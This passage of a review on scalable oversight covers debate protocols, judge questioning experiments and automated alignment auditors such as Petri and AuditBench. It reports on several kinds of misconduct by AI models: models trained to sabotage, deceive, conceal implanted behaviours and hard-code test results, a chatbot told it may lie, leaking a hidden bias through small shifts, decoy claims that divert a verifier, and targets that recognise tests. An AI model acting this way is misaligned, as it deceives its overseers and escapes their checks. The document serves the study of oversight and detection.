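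An honest debater can still lose in this version because the result depends partly on chance. The theorem guarantees it at least a 60% chance of winning a single debate. With a 60% chance each time, it would win the majority of 101 independent repetitions about 98% of the time.

### Letting the prover choose the disputed step

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) avoid writing out the whole argument by changing who chooses the next step. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, only has to give the probability that each is true. Alice then picks the subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. This puts the burden on Alice when neither can find a flaw, because she has to find a mistake in Bob's probabilities.

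Each round's reward to Alice, which Bob loses, is

$$\text{reward} = w \times s \times (\text{answer} - \hat p)$$

Here $\hat p$ is Bob's probability for the claim under dispute, and $s$ is +1 if Alice says $\hat p$ is too low, −1 if she says it is too high, and 0 if she accepts it. The answer is 1 for true and 0 for false. In the last round, the answer comes from human judgement. In earlier rounds, it comes from Bob's own probabilities for the next set of subclaims, which penalizes him for inconsistent estimates. The weight $w$ grows from round to round, so a dishonest Bob who wins early rounds loses more in later ones.

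In the example with four logical steps, Bob knows that exactly one step is false, so he gives each step a 75% chance of being true and the conclusion a 0% chance. Alice picks a step and says that 75% is too low. If $w = 1$, she gains 0.25 when the step is true, which happens 75% of the time, and loses 0.75 otherwise, so her average gain is zero. An honest Alice, whose four steps are all true, would always gain 0.25 by making the same choice against the same estimates.

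This difference shrinks as the number of necessary steps increases. With 1,024 steps, Bob can deny a true conclusion while giving every step a 99.9% chance of being true, and an honest Alice gains only about 0.001. The theorem therefore requires her argument to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if

$$\Pr(\text{wrong conclusion}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. To deny the conclusion of such an argument, Bob has to underestimate at least one step by $1/\rho$ or more, and Alice can point to that step.

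In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two thirds of the studies in a review find that a drug works. With 60 studies, 40 are favourable, and overturning ten of them would remove the majority. To deny the majority, Bob must give the favourable studies an average chance of at least 25% of being wrong, so $\rho = 4$. A chain of 20 steps that must all hold has $\rho = 20$.

Stability matters only when Alice is honest. A dishonest Alice can't profit from an unstable argument, because Bob can doubt it a little everywhere. But the protocol also rejects true conclusions if the prover can't find a stable argument for them. (An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.)

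An honest Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim that her argument uses. Bob needs probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth on average, but he doesn't have to find the flaw. The proof constructs these probabilities by repeatedly testing Bob's estimates against Alice's strategy. This multiplies Bob's computation by eight for every extra subclaim per round, so an argument must divide into only a few subclaims at a time.

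The guaranteed reward for honesty is also small. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels of subclaims, it is 1/256 of the weight of the last round. Bob's estimates have to be accurate enough to keep a dishonest Alice's reward below that level, and the computation this takes grows with the square of the accuracy.

Bob's guarantee holds on average over many questions, provided Alice keeps to one fixed strategy. Bob chooses his strategy in response to hers, whereas an overseer who announces a random rule before the questioning begins moves first. If Alice changes her strategy after training, Bob may have to learn new estimates.

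### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much of a debate the judge has to read. They represent a problem as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob accepts them or names one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, Alice's output for it and its two inputs. For a circuit with $s$ gates, this takes

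$$\log_2 s + 3 \text{ bits}$$

With about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits. Twenty of these only tell the judge which gate to check.

If any of a million input bits could change the answer, the judge has to read at least about 20 of them. This is because a judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each one based on the bits before it, can reach only about a million different bits across all possible inputs. Choosing bits at random would reduce that number by at most three, if the judge may be wrong up to a third of the time.

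The method also works for harder problems, including everything in PSPACE. For these, the circuit carries out the judge's checks from an ordinary debate instead of solving the problem itself. The paper's figure is around 20 bits read for a million-bit input, however hard the problem is, but the theorem allows a constant factor. If the checks needed a circuit of a trillion gates, the formula would give 43 bits, which is still very little to read.

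The result assumes Bob can always find the false gate, which rules out obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could read as little when debaters have limited computing power, and whether debates between actual language models need so few checks.

### Biases too small to dispute

A cross-examiner can also overlook something because no single step is wrong enough to challenge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice reports a probability at each step. She shifts every report slightly up or down depending on a hidden fact that isn't part of the question. The verdict stays almost as accurate and she remains about as likely to win, but anyone who can detect the pattern can now learn the hidden fact from the debate.

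In the paper's example of how this might look in words, the question is whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater proves that it is, but selects true evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but may also come to believe that maintenance was neglected, a claim nobody has examined.

With $K = 1$, an honest cross-examiner objects to errors of about 0.33 percentage points or more. Alice can shift each report by almost 0.04 points with little effect on her chance of winning. Holland and colleagues show that the information revealed grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until the hidden fact is largely known. At 0.04 points per step, this theorem guarantees a substantial leak only after millions of steps. Less sensitive protocols allow larger shifts, so they could leak information faster.

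The countermeasure lets the cross-examiner object to a pattern across several steps. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, while a consistent shift remains, so averaging over 100 steps can reveal a shift ten times smaller than one step could. Averaging over 256 steps can catch a shift of about 0.04 points. Alice's chance of winning then falls below 1%, while an honest debater keeps at least a 60% chance. However, the judge has to examine the whole series of steps instead of one, and Alice can still use shifts too small to detect in a series of the chosen length.

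## Do judges who ask questions reach better verdicts?

The theorems about debate concern idealized debaters and judges. In experiments, a person or a weaker model reads the arguments, sometimes asks questions, and picks an answer. These judges nearly always choose their questions freely, so the results are better evidence on whether questioning helps than on how to choose the questions.

### Questioning human experts

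Michael and colleagues had judges answer questions about science-fiction stories that they couldn't read. The debaters and consultants could read the whole story and show the judge short, verified quotations from it. Most of the 19 participants, who served as both experts and judges, came from a university debating team. In each round, the judge could write anything, such as a question, a challenge, or an explanation of what still seemed doubtful. The judge also gave a probability for each answer. Debaters could see these probabilities, so a dishonest debater knew how well their argument was persuading the judge.

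Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Careful questioning brought out the evidence in some consultancies.

The consultancy judges also went on asking for longer than their scoring rule justified. Each extra round cost them 0.05 bits, but a round of consultancy brought only about 0.01 bits on average, compared with 0.09 in debate. Their average score was −1.24. A judge who gave both answers 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1. They may have expected more from the consultant's next answer than they got. (They earned an hourly wage whatever their score, so they also had little reason to hurry.)

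Debate judges sometimes made the opposite mistake of stopping too early. A quarter of their wrong verdicts came after a single round, and another 8% came immediately after the judge had changed sides, before the other debater could reply. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait one more round in both cases. This would give a judge who otherwise decides one round at a time a simple plan fixed in advance, but they didn't test it.

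The comparison between debate and consultancy wasn't perfectly controlled. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, and the participants changed in between. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Judges did better with dishonest GPT-4 consultants (87%) than with honest ones (74%), apparently because GPT-4 was bad at lying. That result may not hold for current models.

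### Adding questions to a debate

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested directly whether a judge's questions improve a debate. They used similar stories, with GPT-4-Turbo as the expert. In the test phase, 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts in four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who questioned the experts | Wrong verdicts |
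|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Nobody | 12% |
| Interactive debate | The human judge | 12% |
| Static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo | 22% for both forms of consultancy together |
| Interactive consultancy | The human judge | |

Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because questions let a judge direct the debate towards whatever they are most unsure about. But the result doesn't rule out a modest benefit, because with roughly 240 verdicts per arrangement, a true difference of about six percentage points in either direction could still produce identical results. The judges could also speak only twice in each three-round debate.

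The mistakes in debate suggest another reason why questions added little. In 67% of the wrong verdicts, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. A question from the judge could in principle have led the debater to provide a better one, but the judge had no way of knowing it existed.

In consultancy, the judge's questions mattered more and often failed. Khan and colleagues attribute 74% of the wrong verdicts there to the judge's failure to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. When the judge asks for passages that contradict the consultant's answer, an honest consultant has no strong ones to give and a dishonest one hides them, so both can respond in the same way. The judge then learns nothing from the response, as in the earlier example of the model that may have deleted a log file. Khan and colleagues saw no significant difference between consultancies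 where GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and those where the human judge did, but that comparison didn't control how either one chose its questions.

Questions didn't help when language models judged the debates either. On a larger set of 400 story questions, model judges were less accurate when GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters. But in consultancy, model judges became more accurate as the number of rounds rose, up to the maximum of six. Khan and colleagues suspect that asking more questions makes the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant. Questioning therefore seems most useful when there is no opponent to challenge what the consultant says.

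### When the judge can see the evidence

In the story experiments, the judge lacks information that the experts have. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images, with language models as judges. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks. Without hidden information, debate also didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

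Some of this work let the judge ask questions between rounds. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this in preliminary runs, found no significant effect on accuracy, and left judge questions out of its main experiments. In those experiments, a model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

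Adding the critic raised the judge's score, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. Removing all the later exchanges between the two sides had no measurable effect, so most of the benefit came from a single independent critique that pointed the judge to a possible error, without a sequence of questions. In the two pairs that did not improve, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them.

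Newer studies look at judges who already have an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models with mainstream or sceptical beliefs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 without being able to ask them questions, and chose again.

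Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, in which they asked no questions, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy, in which they questioned the expert. This is weak evidence against questioning, because consultancy also lacks an opponent and the groups were small. After debate 53 of 92 judges were right, compared with 39 of 80 after consultancy, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in four. The debate group also started below 50%, so even random guessing would have improved its result, and it would get at least 53 of 92 right about 9% of the time.

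Model judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance, and it also did worse after consultancy. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate gave them less new information.

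### Challenging the weakest claim

Human judges in these studies followed no stated rule for choosing questions. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) gives the questioner a rule. In its protocol, Prover-Verifier Deliberation, a prover model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five separate claims. A verifier model then accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the single claim that looks most suspicious or least justified. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer, and the verifier decides again, up to 12 times. If the verifier accepts and the prover has never changed its answer, the system reports the answer as reliable.

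The verifier challenges whichever claim looks weakest at that moment, without planning later challenges. But the most suspicious claim isn't always the most informative one to challenge. Suppose the verifier thinks one claim is 60% likely to be true, but can judge the prover's defence of it correctly only 55% of the time. It thinks another claim is 80% likely to be true and can check it perfectly. Challenging the first claim gains about 0.007 bits of information about whether it is true, while the second gains 0.72 bits. A greedy questioner who calculated these gains would challenge the second claim, although it looks less suspicious.

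Sedoc and colleagues tested the protocol on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. The verifier accepted 77% of the answers without a change. Of those, 84.2% were correct, compared with 52.2% of the rest, so the verdicts helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

Under the original instructions, the verifier could accept an argument without asking anything, and about 24 of the 152 answers it accepted were wrong. When the instructions required at least one challenge first, it accepted 65% of the answers, and 89.9% of those were correct. That is about 13 wrong answers among 129 accepted. The stricter verifier accepted 11 fewer wrong answers, but also 12 fewer right ones. A minimum number of questions can still be a useful safeguard, because a single model playing both roles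 in one response always accepted its own answer unless the instructions required a challenge.

A method with no questioner did about as well. Sedoc and colleagues had Sonnet answer each question eight times independently. All eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of these unanimous answers were correct. This took eight model calls per question, compared with about three for the original protocol and six for the stricter one. The two methods caught different mistakes. The stricter verifier withheld 8 of the 12 unanimous answers that were wrong, but also 27 that were right.

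Zhang and colleagues give different figures for the same pair of models on GPQA Diamond. The verifier accepted 101 of the prover's 151 correct first answers and 7 of its 47 wrong ones without a change, so 93.5% of the 108 answers it accepted were correct.

This advantage disappeared on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of harder questions from many academic fields. On 513 multiple-choice questions, the same pair of models accepted 32.1% of wrong first answers and 25.0% of correct ones, so acceptance was no sign that an answer was correct. The protocol can still work on these questions with more capable models. With GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, 36.9% of wrong first answers and 73.5% of correct ones were accepted.

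One possible explanation is that Haiku challenged only the claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess at all. A rule of challenging suspicious claims fails when the questioner knows too little to suspect anything. Looking further ahead wouldn't fix this, just as it couldn't make up for a missing hypothesis in the guessing games.

### Defending an answer known to be wrong

In the tests so far, the prover defended the answer it believed. Zhang and colleagues also gave Sonnet the correct answer to each GPQA Diamond question and instructed it to defend a wrong one. In the naive version, Sonnet picked a plausible wrong answer and argued for it. In the strategic version, they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence. They didn't tell Haiku about the instructions in either version.

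Haiku accepted 12 of 198 naive defences (6.1%) and 18 of 198 strategic ones (9.1%), a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.307). Three naive runs and one strategic run ended because the prover's output didn't follow the required format. The researchers counted these as rejections, but there were too few to change this conclusion.

Sonnet's honest wrong answers passed more often, in 7 of 47 cases (14.9%). Honest mistakes occur mainly on hard questions, where the verifier is also likely to struggle, while the deliberate wrong answers covered all 198 questions, including easy ones, so the difference doesn't mean that lies are easier to detect than mistakes. Sonnet may also argue less convincingly for an answer it knows to be false.

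Neither version tests how well a prover can exploit the rule for choosing challenges. Zhang and colleagues don't report telling the prover how the verifier picks its targets, and they didn't train the prover against the verifier. A prover that knew the rule could include a claim that looks weak but is easy to defend, to draw the challenge away from the real flaw. The rule would also help little against an obfuscated argument, for the reasons given earlier. The paper's guarantee against accepting false claims doesn't cover these tests, because the verifier ran no reference checks.

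### Interrogating two chatbots

In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) recorded which questions people ask when they know a chatbot may be lying. Visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two chatbots, both running on GPT-4.1, about a fictional crime. In one scenario, someone had used a festival's email account to send an offensive message. The guilty chatbot was allowed but not required to lie, while the innocent one was instructed to tell the truth. Visitors could ask each chatbot up to four questions before deciding which one to shut off. Neither chatbot saw the other's conversation.

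Players found the guilty chatbot in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6%, when guessing would have been right half the time. The most common approach was to put nearly the same questions to both chatbots, which players did in 64.8% of games. This had no significant link with success. The researchers also identified three other types of question, and a game could contain more than one:

| Type of question | Share of games | Success with it | Success without it |
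|---|---|---|---|
| About a specific fact, such as a time or an access log | 42.9% | 52.8% | 59.5% |
| Direct accusation, such as "You are lying" | 37.1% | 50.6% | 60.2% |
| What the other chatbot would say | 6.7% | 57.1% | 56.6% |

An accusation reveals little here, because a guilty chatbot can deny it just as an innocent one would. Asking what the other chatbot would say is a trick from a riddle about two guards, one of whom always lies. The trick works in the riddle because the liar is predictable, but it fails here because the guilty chatbot may tell the truth whenever that helps it.

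Candussio and colleagues suggest that accusers were trying to confirm a suspicion instead of testing it, and that the accusation gave the chatbot a chance to deny it convincingly. Both explanations are plausible, but players chose their own questions, so the link between accusations and lower success is only a correlation. Accusers could have done worse even if accusations did no harm. They may have made an accusation because earlier questions had led nowhere, or after already settling on the wrong chatbot. Accusations may also have been more common in difficult scenarios. Players' success rate was lowest, at 46.7%, in the scenario where a villain impersonated a superhero.

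The correlation itself is also uncertain. The percentages come from 78 of 154 games with an accusation and 157 of 261 without one. Chance would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time, even before adjusting for the several types of question the researchers examined.

Asking more questions didn't clearly help. Players who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time, almost exactly the average. This is another correlation, since players could stop when they felt sure, so those who continued may have been in harder games.

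The answers contained more information than the players used. The guilty chatbot asked questions back three times as often as the innocent one and hedged in 29.8% of its answers, compared with 16.6%. A simple statistical model trained on such features of the same conversations found the guilty chatbot in 75.6% of games. Unlike the players, the model could learn from games with a known culprit. Still, the players could have gained a lot by interpreting the answers better, even with the same questions.

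### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to assign judges at random to greedy or planned questioning. The closest is Khan and colleagues' comparison of debates with and without questions from the judge, which found equal accuracy. The judges could have chosen each question greedily or planned a sequence, but if they behaved like the people in the guessing games, they mostly thought one question ahead. The result could therefore mean that questions add little to a debate, or that these judges didn't ask useful ones.

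Planning might solve a problem seen in the consultancy results, which is how to get evidence from someone who wants to hide it. A judge could first have the consultant commit to details of a scene, then ask for a verified quotation from the scene that would confirm or contradict those details. Some judges may have tried this on their own, but neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues compared it with other ways of asking questions.

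Zhang and colleagues propose, but haven't run, a randomised study of human reviewers. One group would review a whole claim at once, a second would make small checks with the evidence provided, and a third would make small checks but have to request the evidence. Comparing the first two groups would show whether dividing up the review helps, and comparing the last two would show whether requesting evidence adds anything. The study wouldn't compare greedy and planned questioning, because it doesn't vary the rule for choosing the next check.

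In a direct test, two groups of judges would have the same experts, cases and number of questions. One group would choose each question for its immediate value, and the other would prepare a sequence of questions or think through possible answers first. The researchers would also have to check the transcripts to confirm that the groups asked differently. If planning raised accuracy in consultancy from 78% to 84%, the test would need about 670 independent verdicts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Khan and colleagues collected 953 verdicts across all four of their arrangements.

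## How do automated auditors of AI models choose their questions?

An automated auditor is a language model that questions another model, so researchers can repeat the same investigation hundreds of times and count how often it succeeds. The auditors described here read the conversation so far and write whatever message seems promising, without calculating expected information gain. How far ahead they plan depends mostly on what their developers prepare for them and what notes the auditors keep.

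### How Petri runs an audit

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and reports that it has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026), Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, in May 2026, along with the release of version 3.0. The newest version in Meridian Labs' change log that month was 3.0.9.

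Petri uses three models: an auditor, a target (the model under test) and a judge. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes how they work together:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction. In one example, it tells the auditor to play a user at the start of a manic episode and see whether the target will support a destructive plan.
2. The auditor plans the scenario, writes the target's system prompt, invents any tools the scenario needs and sends the first message. Here, a user who has been awake for two days wants to empty their savings, drive to Nevada and start a new life.
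3. After each reply, the auditor writes the next message, makes up the results of any tools the target has used, or rolls the conversation back to an earlier point.
4. The conversation ends when the auditor stops it or reaches the turn limit, which is 30 by default in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.
5. The judge reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on qualities such as sycophancy, citing particular messages. It also rates the audit itself, for example on how realistic the scenario was.

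The researcher fixes the topic, the turn limit and the scoring criteria in advance. The auditor chooses the system prompt before the conversation starts, and chooses the messages, tool results and rollbacks as it goes along. An add-on called Dish settles more of these choices in advance. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that Dish runs the target inside real coding software, which supplies the system prompt and the tools, while the auditor still directs the conversation.

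### Planning the scenario in advance

*Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* compares a more planned audit with a more improvised one. The improvised audit gave the auditor a short seed and left it to invent the rest. In the planned one, the auditor received a blueprint that specified the files, the tools, the system prompt, the character it should play and how to run the audit. Language models wrote each blueprint in stages, starting with a one- or two-page story about how an AI agent might sabotage safety research. Other models checked the drafts for realism and consistency.

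The researchers ran 16 scenarios five times in each version, making 160 audits of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They found no clear sabotage in either version, so the experiment can't show which one is better at detecting it. The audits with a blueprint were more consistent. Their files were nearly the same in every repeat, and differences arose mainly from the target's own choices. Without a blueprint, the task, the opportunity for sabotage and the amount of probing all changed between repeats, so the researchers couldn't tell which change had affected the target's behaviour.

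When the judge flagged an improvised audit, it was often because the auditor had nudged the target towards sabotage. Blueprints prohibited this, but the auditor sometimes did it anyway. The planned audits produced fewer suspicious transcripts, but those that remained after checking were more concerning.

### An investigator with notes and tools

Petri's auditor starts from a particular scenario, but the investigator in AuditBench, the set of 56 models introduced earlier, has to work out from scratch what is wrong with the target. The investigator runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It keeps a research log of its observations and a separate list of suspected behaviours, from which it draws its final guesses (Sheshadri and colleagues). A second model then decides whether any guess matches the implanted behaviour.

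Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each target with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 runs per set. The investigator could always hold ordinary conversations. The table gives the share of runs in which one of its guesses was right:

| Tools in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts and summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| One unusual prompt at a time (three tools) | 34.5–35.0% |
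| Batches of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of user messages written by the target | 53.2% |
| Batches of replies whose opening words the tool dictates | 51.6% |
| Changing the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three batch tools use the same kinds of prompt as the three single-prompt tools, but another model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, following the investigator's hint if there is one, and sends them all to the target. Left to itself, the investigator rarely used the single-prompt tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could ask the target to continue a piece of text, it never did.

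Success rates varied widely between targets. Half of the targets had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also used two methods of training them not to confess. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest targets, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, so a greater variety of prompts helps much less when a model has learned to conceal its behaviour well.

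### Following up clues

Some of the investigator's successes resemble the earlier example with the four servers, in which the overseer learned where to look from a question that revealed nothing about guilt. One group of models gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this, because the investigator didn't know which users to imitate. When a tool had the target write user messages, the target produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to pose as staff from different AI companies and compare the replies, although the messages themselves were not evidence of favouritism. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one target and 14 of 16 on another.

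In other runs, the investigator had a good clue and didn't use it. One target hard-coded the expected test results for impossible programming problems and presented this as a complete solution. A tool that reads the target's internal activity pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for hard-coded results. In another case, summaries from Petri described a target that became increasingly enthusiastic as conversations went on, but the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

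A clue can also mislead the investigator. When it read the Petri summaries, it sent the target about a third as many messages as it did without them. In half of these runs, it used those messages to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never considered otherwise. With the summaries, it identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but it identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60. Petri's standard seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, not behaviours like these.

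An earlier investigator, described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, had a similar weakness. It tried to discover the hidden goal of a specially trained model, but it succeeded 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Repetition alone could explain this increase, since four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success about 43% of the time. No single agent has to plan better for this to work, because separate investigations start with different questions and one bad early guess doesn't affect the others.

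### When the questions work but the report fails

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide the sabotage from auditors. They audited these models and two harmless ones with an internal version of Petri, using about 700 seeds and 2,100 conversations, as in a real audit before release. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to read the results, and classified all five correctly.

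The automated report on its own identified only one of the three saboteurs, although the auditor's questions had exposed the other two. In one conversation, a target wrote in its private reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Summaries of individual conversations nearly always mentioned such evidence, but the system lost it when combining thousands of summaries, many of which described milder misbehaviour. Better questions wouldn't have solved this problem. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

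### Fixed questions in fresh conversations

An auditor can also ask every model the same questions, each in a new conversation. Prasanna, Tay and Westover used this method in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (October 2026) to test a way around concealment. For each of 14 AuditBench models, they trained a second model, the student, to imitate its replies to ordinary requests, hoping the student would pick up the hidden behaviour without fully learning to conceal it.

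The models answered each of 50 fixed questions, such as "What makes you different from other AI assistants?", four times. Under the system prompt that pushed hardest for disclosure, the original models confessed in an average of 22% of their answers. The students confessed in 65%, measured at the stage of training when each confessed most.

Prasanna and colleagues then tested whether an auditor that didn't know the behaviours could use these answers. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few randomly chosen answers and asked it to describe the hidden behaviour, without a list of possibilities or a chance to ask anything else. With three answers, it identified at least the general topic 78% of the time for the students and 38% for the original models. The gap narrowed with more answers.

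Both groups were asked the same questions, so this result shows the effect of changing the respondent, not the questioning. It also can't be compared with the AuditBench investigator's results, because getting the topic right was enough to count as a success and all 14 original models came from the group that is easiest to audit. The students' gains in confession were much smaller when the original models had received the stronger training against confessing.

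The fixed list did make it practical to compare hundreds of versions of the students. Prasanna and colleagues point out that a full investigation by an agent is expensive and produces a single verdict, while 200 answers to the same questions give a rate that researchers can follow throughout training. When they ran the method on a model with no implanted behaviour, its rate of false confessions never rose above 1.5% for 12 of the 14 behaviours. For the other two, emotional bonding and self-promotion, the rate reached 16.5%, mainly because the model made up a goal when the prompt pressed it to name one.

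### Follow-up questions written in advance

Follow-up questions usually depend on the last answer, but some are general enough to prepare beforehand. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 163,016 conversations labelled by whether the model knowingly says something false. They made about three quarters of these by adding a follow-up, such as "Did you answer accurately?", to an existing conversation. The first answer and the reply to the follow-up can each be honest or deceptive. Most follow-ups come from a large fixed set, and a language model wrote the others.

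The dataset is used to train probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its words. To monitor an AI agent, Hollinsworth and colleagues add a follow-up question after every action. They fill in the answer themselves instead of letting the agent respond, first with "Yes." and then with "No.", and compare the probe's scores for the two. The agent therefore can't avoid detection by choosing a convincing denial, but the method fails if the agent's internal activity doesn't distinguish a true answer from a false one.

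The wording of the question still matters. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried three questions, ranging from a general one about actions that went against the user's intent to a specific one about a hidden side task. In one set of long tasks, they needed the specific question to avoid false alarms. But an overseer can only ask a specific question about a kind of misconduct it has already thought of.

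### Single questions or long conversations

The success of AuditBench's batch tools shows that batches of separate prompts are a useful addition to a long conversation, but not that they would beat conversation with an equal number of questions. The comparison doesn't give both methods the same number of answers. The investigator's limit of 25,000 tokens covers only the text it writes itself, so one batch of 100 replies, with up to 128 tokens each, can add up to 12,800 tokens of evidence without counting towards that limit. The investigator could also follow up on anything it found in a batch.

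If an auditor can get 30 replies from a target, whether it should start 30 fresh conversations or hold one long one would depend on the behaviour it is looking for. If the behaviour has an independent 5% chance of appearing in any reply, 30 fresh conversations have about a 79% chance of showing it at least once. Replies in one long conversation influence each other, so 30 of them may provide much less independent evidence. But single-reply conversations can't show that a model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, however many the auditor starts.

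A single question can still get such a model to describe its behaviour. The original AuditBench model with this behaviour disclosed it in 22.5% of its answers to the fixed questions under the most direct prompt, and its student did so in over 80%. This works only if the model can describe its own behaviour and does so when asked.

### Training an investigator

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train an auditor to choose its questions. The auditor carries out many practice investigations, and training makes the choices that led to a high reward more likely. In 2025 work cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, Chowdhury and others trained investigators this way to find prompts that elicit a specified harmful behaviour.

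If the reward comes only at the end of an investigation, an early question can earn credit for what it made possible later. The auditor can then learn to plan, like the small models trained on two-step rewards in the guessing games. But a long investigation produces only one score for dozens of choices, so the auditor needs many practice runs to learn which choices helped.

The auditor will also learn whatever earns the reward, whether or not it is good auditing. For example, training an auditor to produce transcripts that the judge flags would reinforce the nudging seen in the blueprint experiment.

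### When the target recognises the audit

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so the auditor may learn little from good behaviour.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of clue that a model is being tested. Some come from the task itself, such as unusual authority or access to secrets, and removing them would defeat the purpose of the test. Others come from a badly simulated environment, such as an implausible user or tools that return inconsistent results. In the blueprint experiment, one target wrote "I'm in a mock environment!" in response to something odd in its data. There were three clear cases like this in the 80 improvised audits and none in the 80 planned ones. If both versions were equally likely to be recognised, all three cases would fall in the same group by chance about one time in four, so this is only weak evidence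 that planning helps.

Longer questioning gives the target more opportunities to notice such clues. If each turn had an independent 2% chance of giving the test away, a 30-turn conversation would do so about 45% of the time. A sequence of questions can also form a suspicious pattern even if each message looks natural. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* found that a tool for writing more natural prompts reduced unrealistic behaviour by the simulated user. The realism of the whole audit improved little, because the main obstacles were its narrative structure and the harmful nature of the scenario. This is indirect support for the concern about long probing sequences, since a short audit can also have an implausible plot.

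Anthropic tried two ways to make automated audits more realistic. It added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends it back for rewriting if it seems unrealistic, and it wrote seeds with more background detail so that the auditor had less to invent. On Claude models, the classifier reduced the rate at which targets said they were in a test by a median of 37.2%, the new seeds by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. These figures count only cases where the target said so, and a target may recognise a test without mentioning it.

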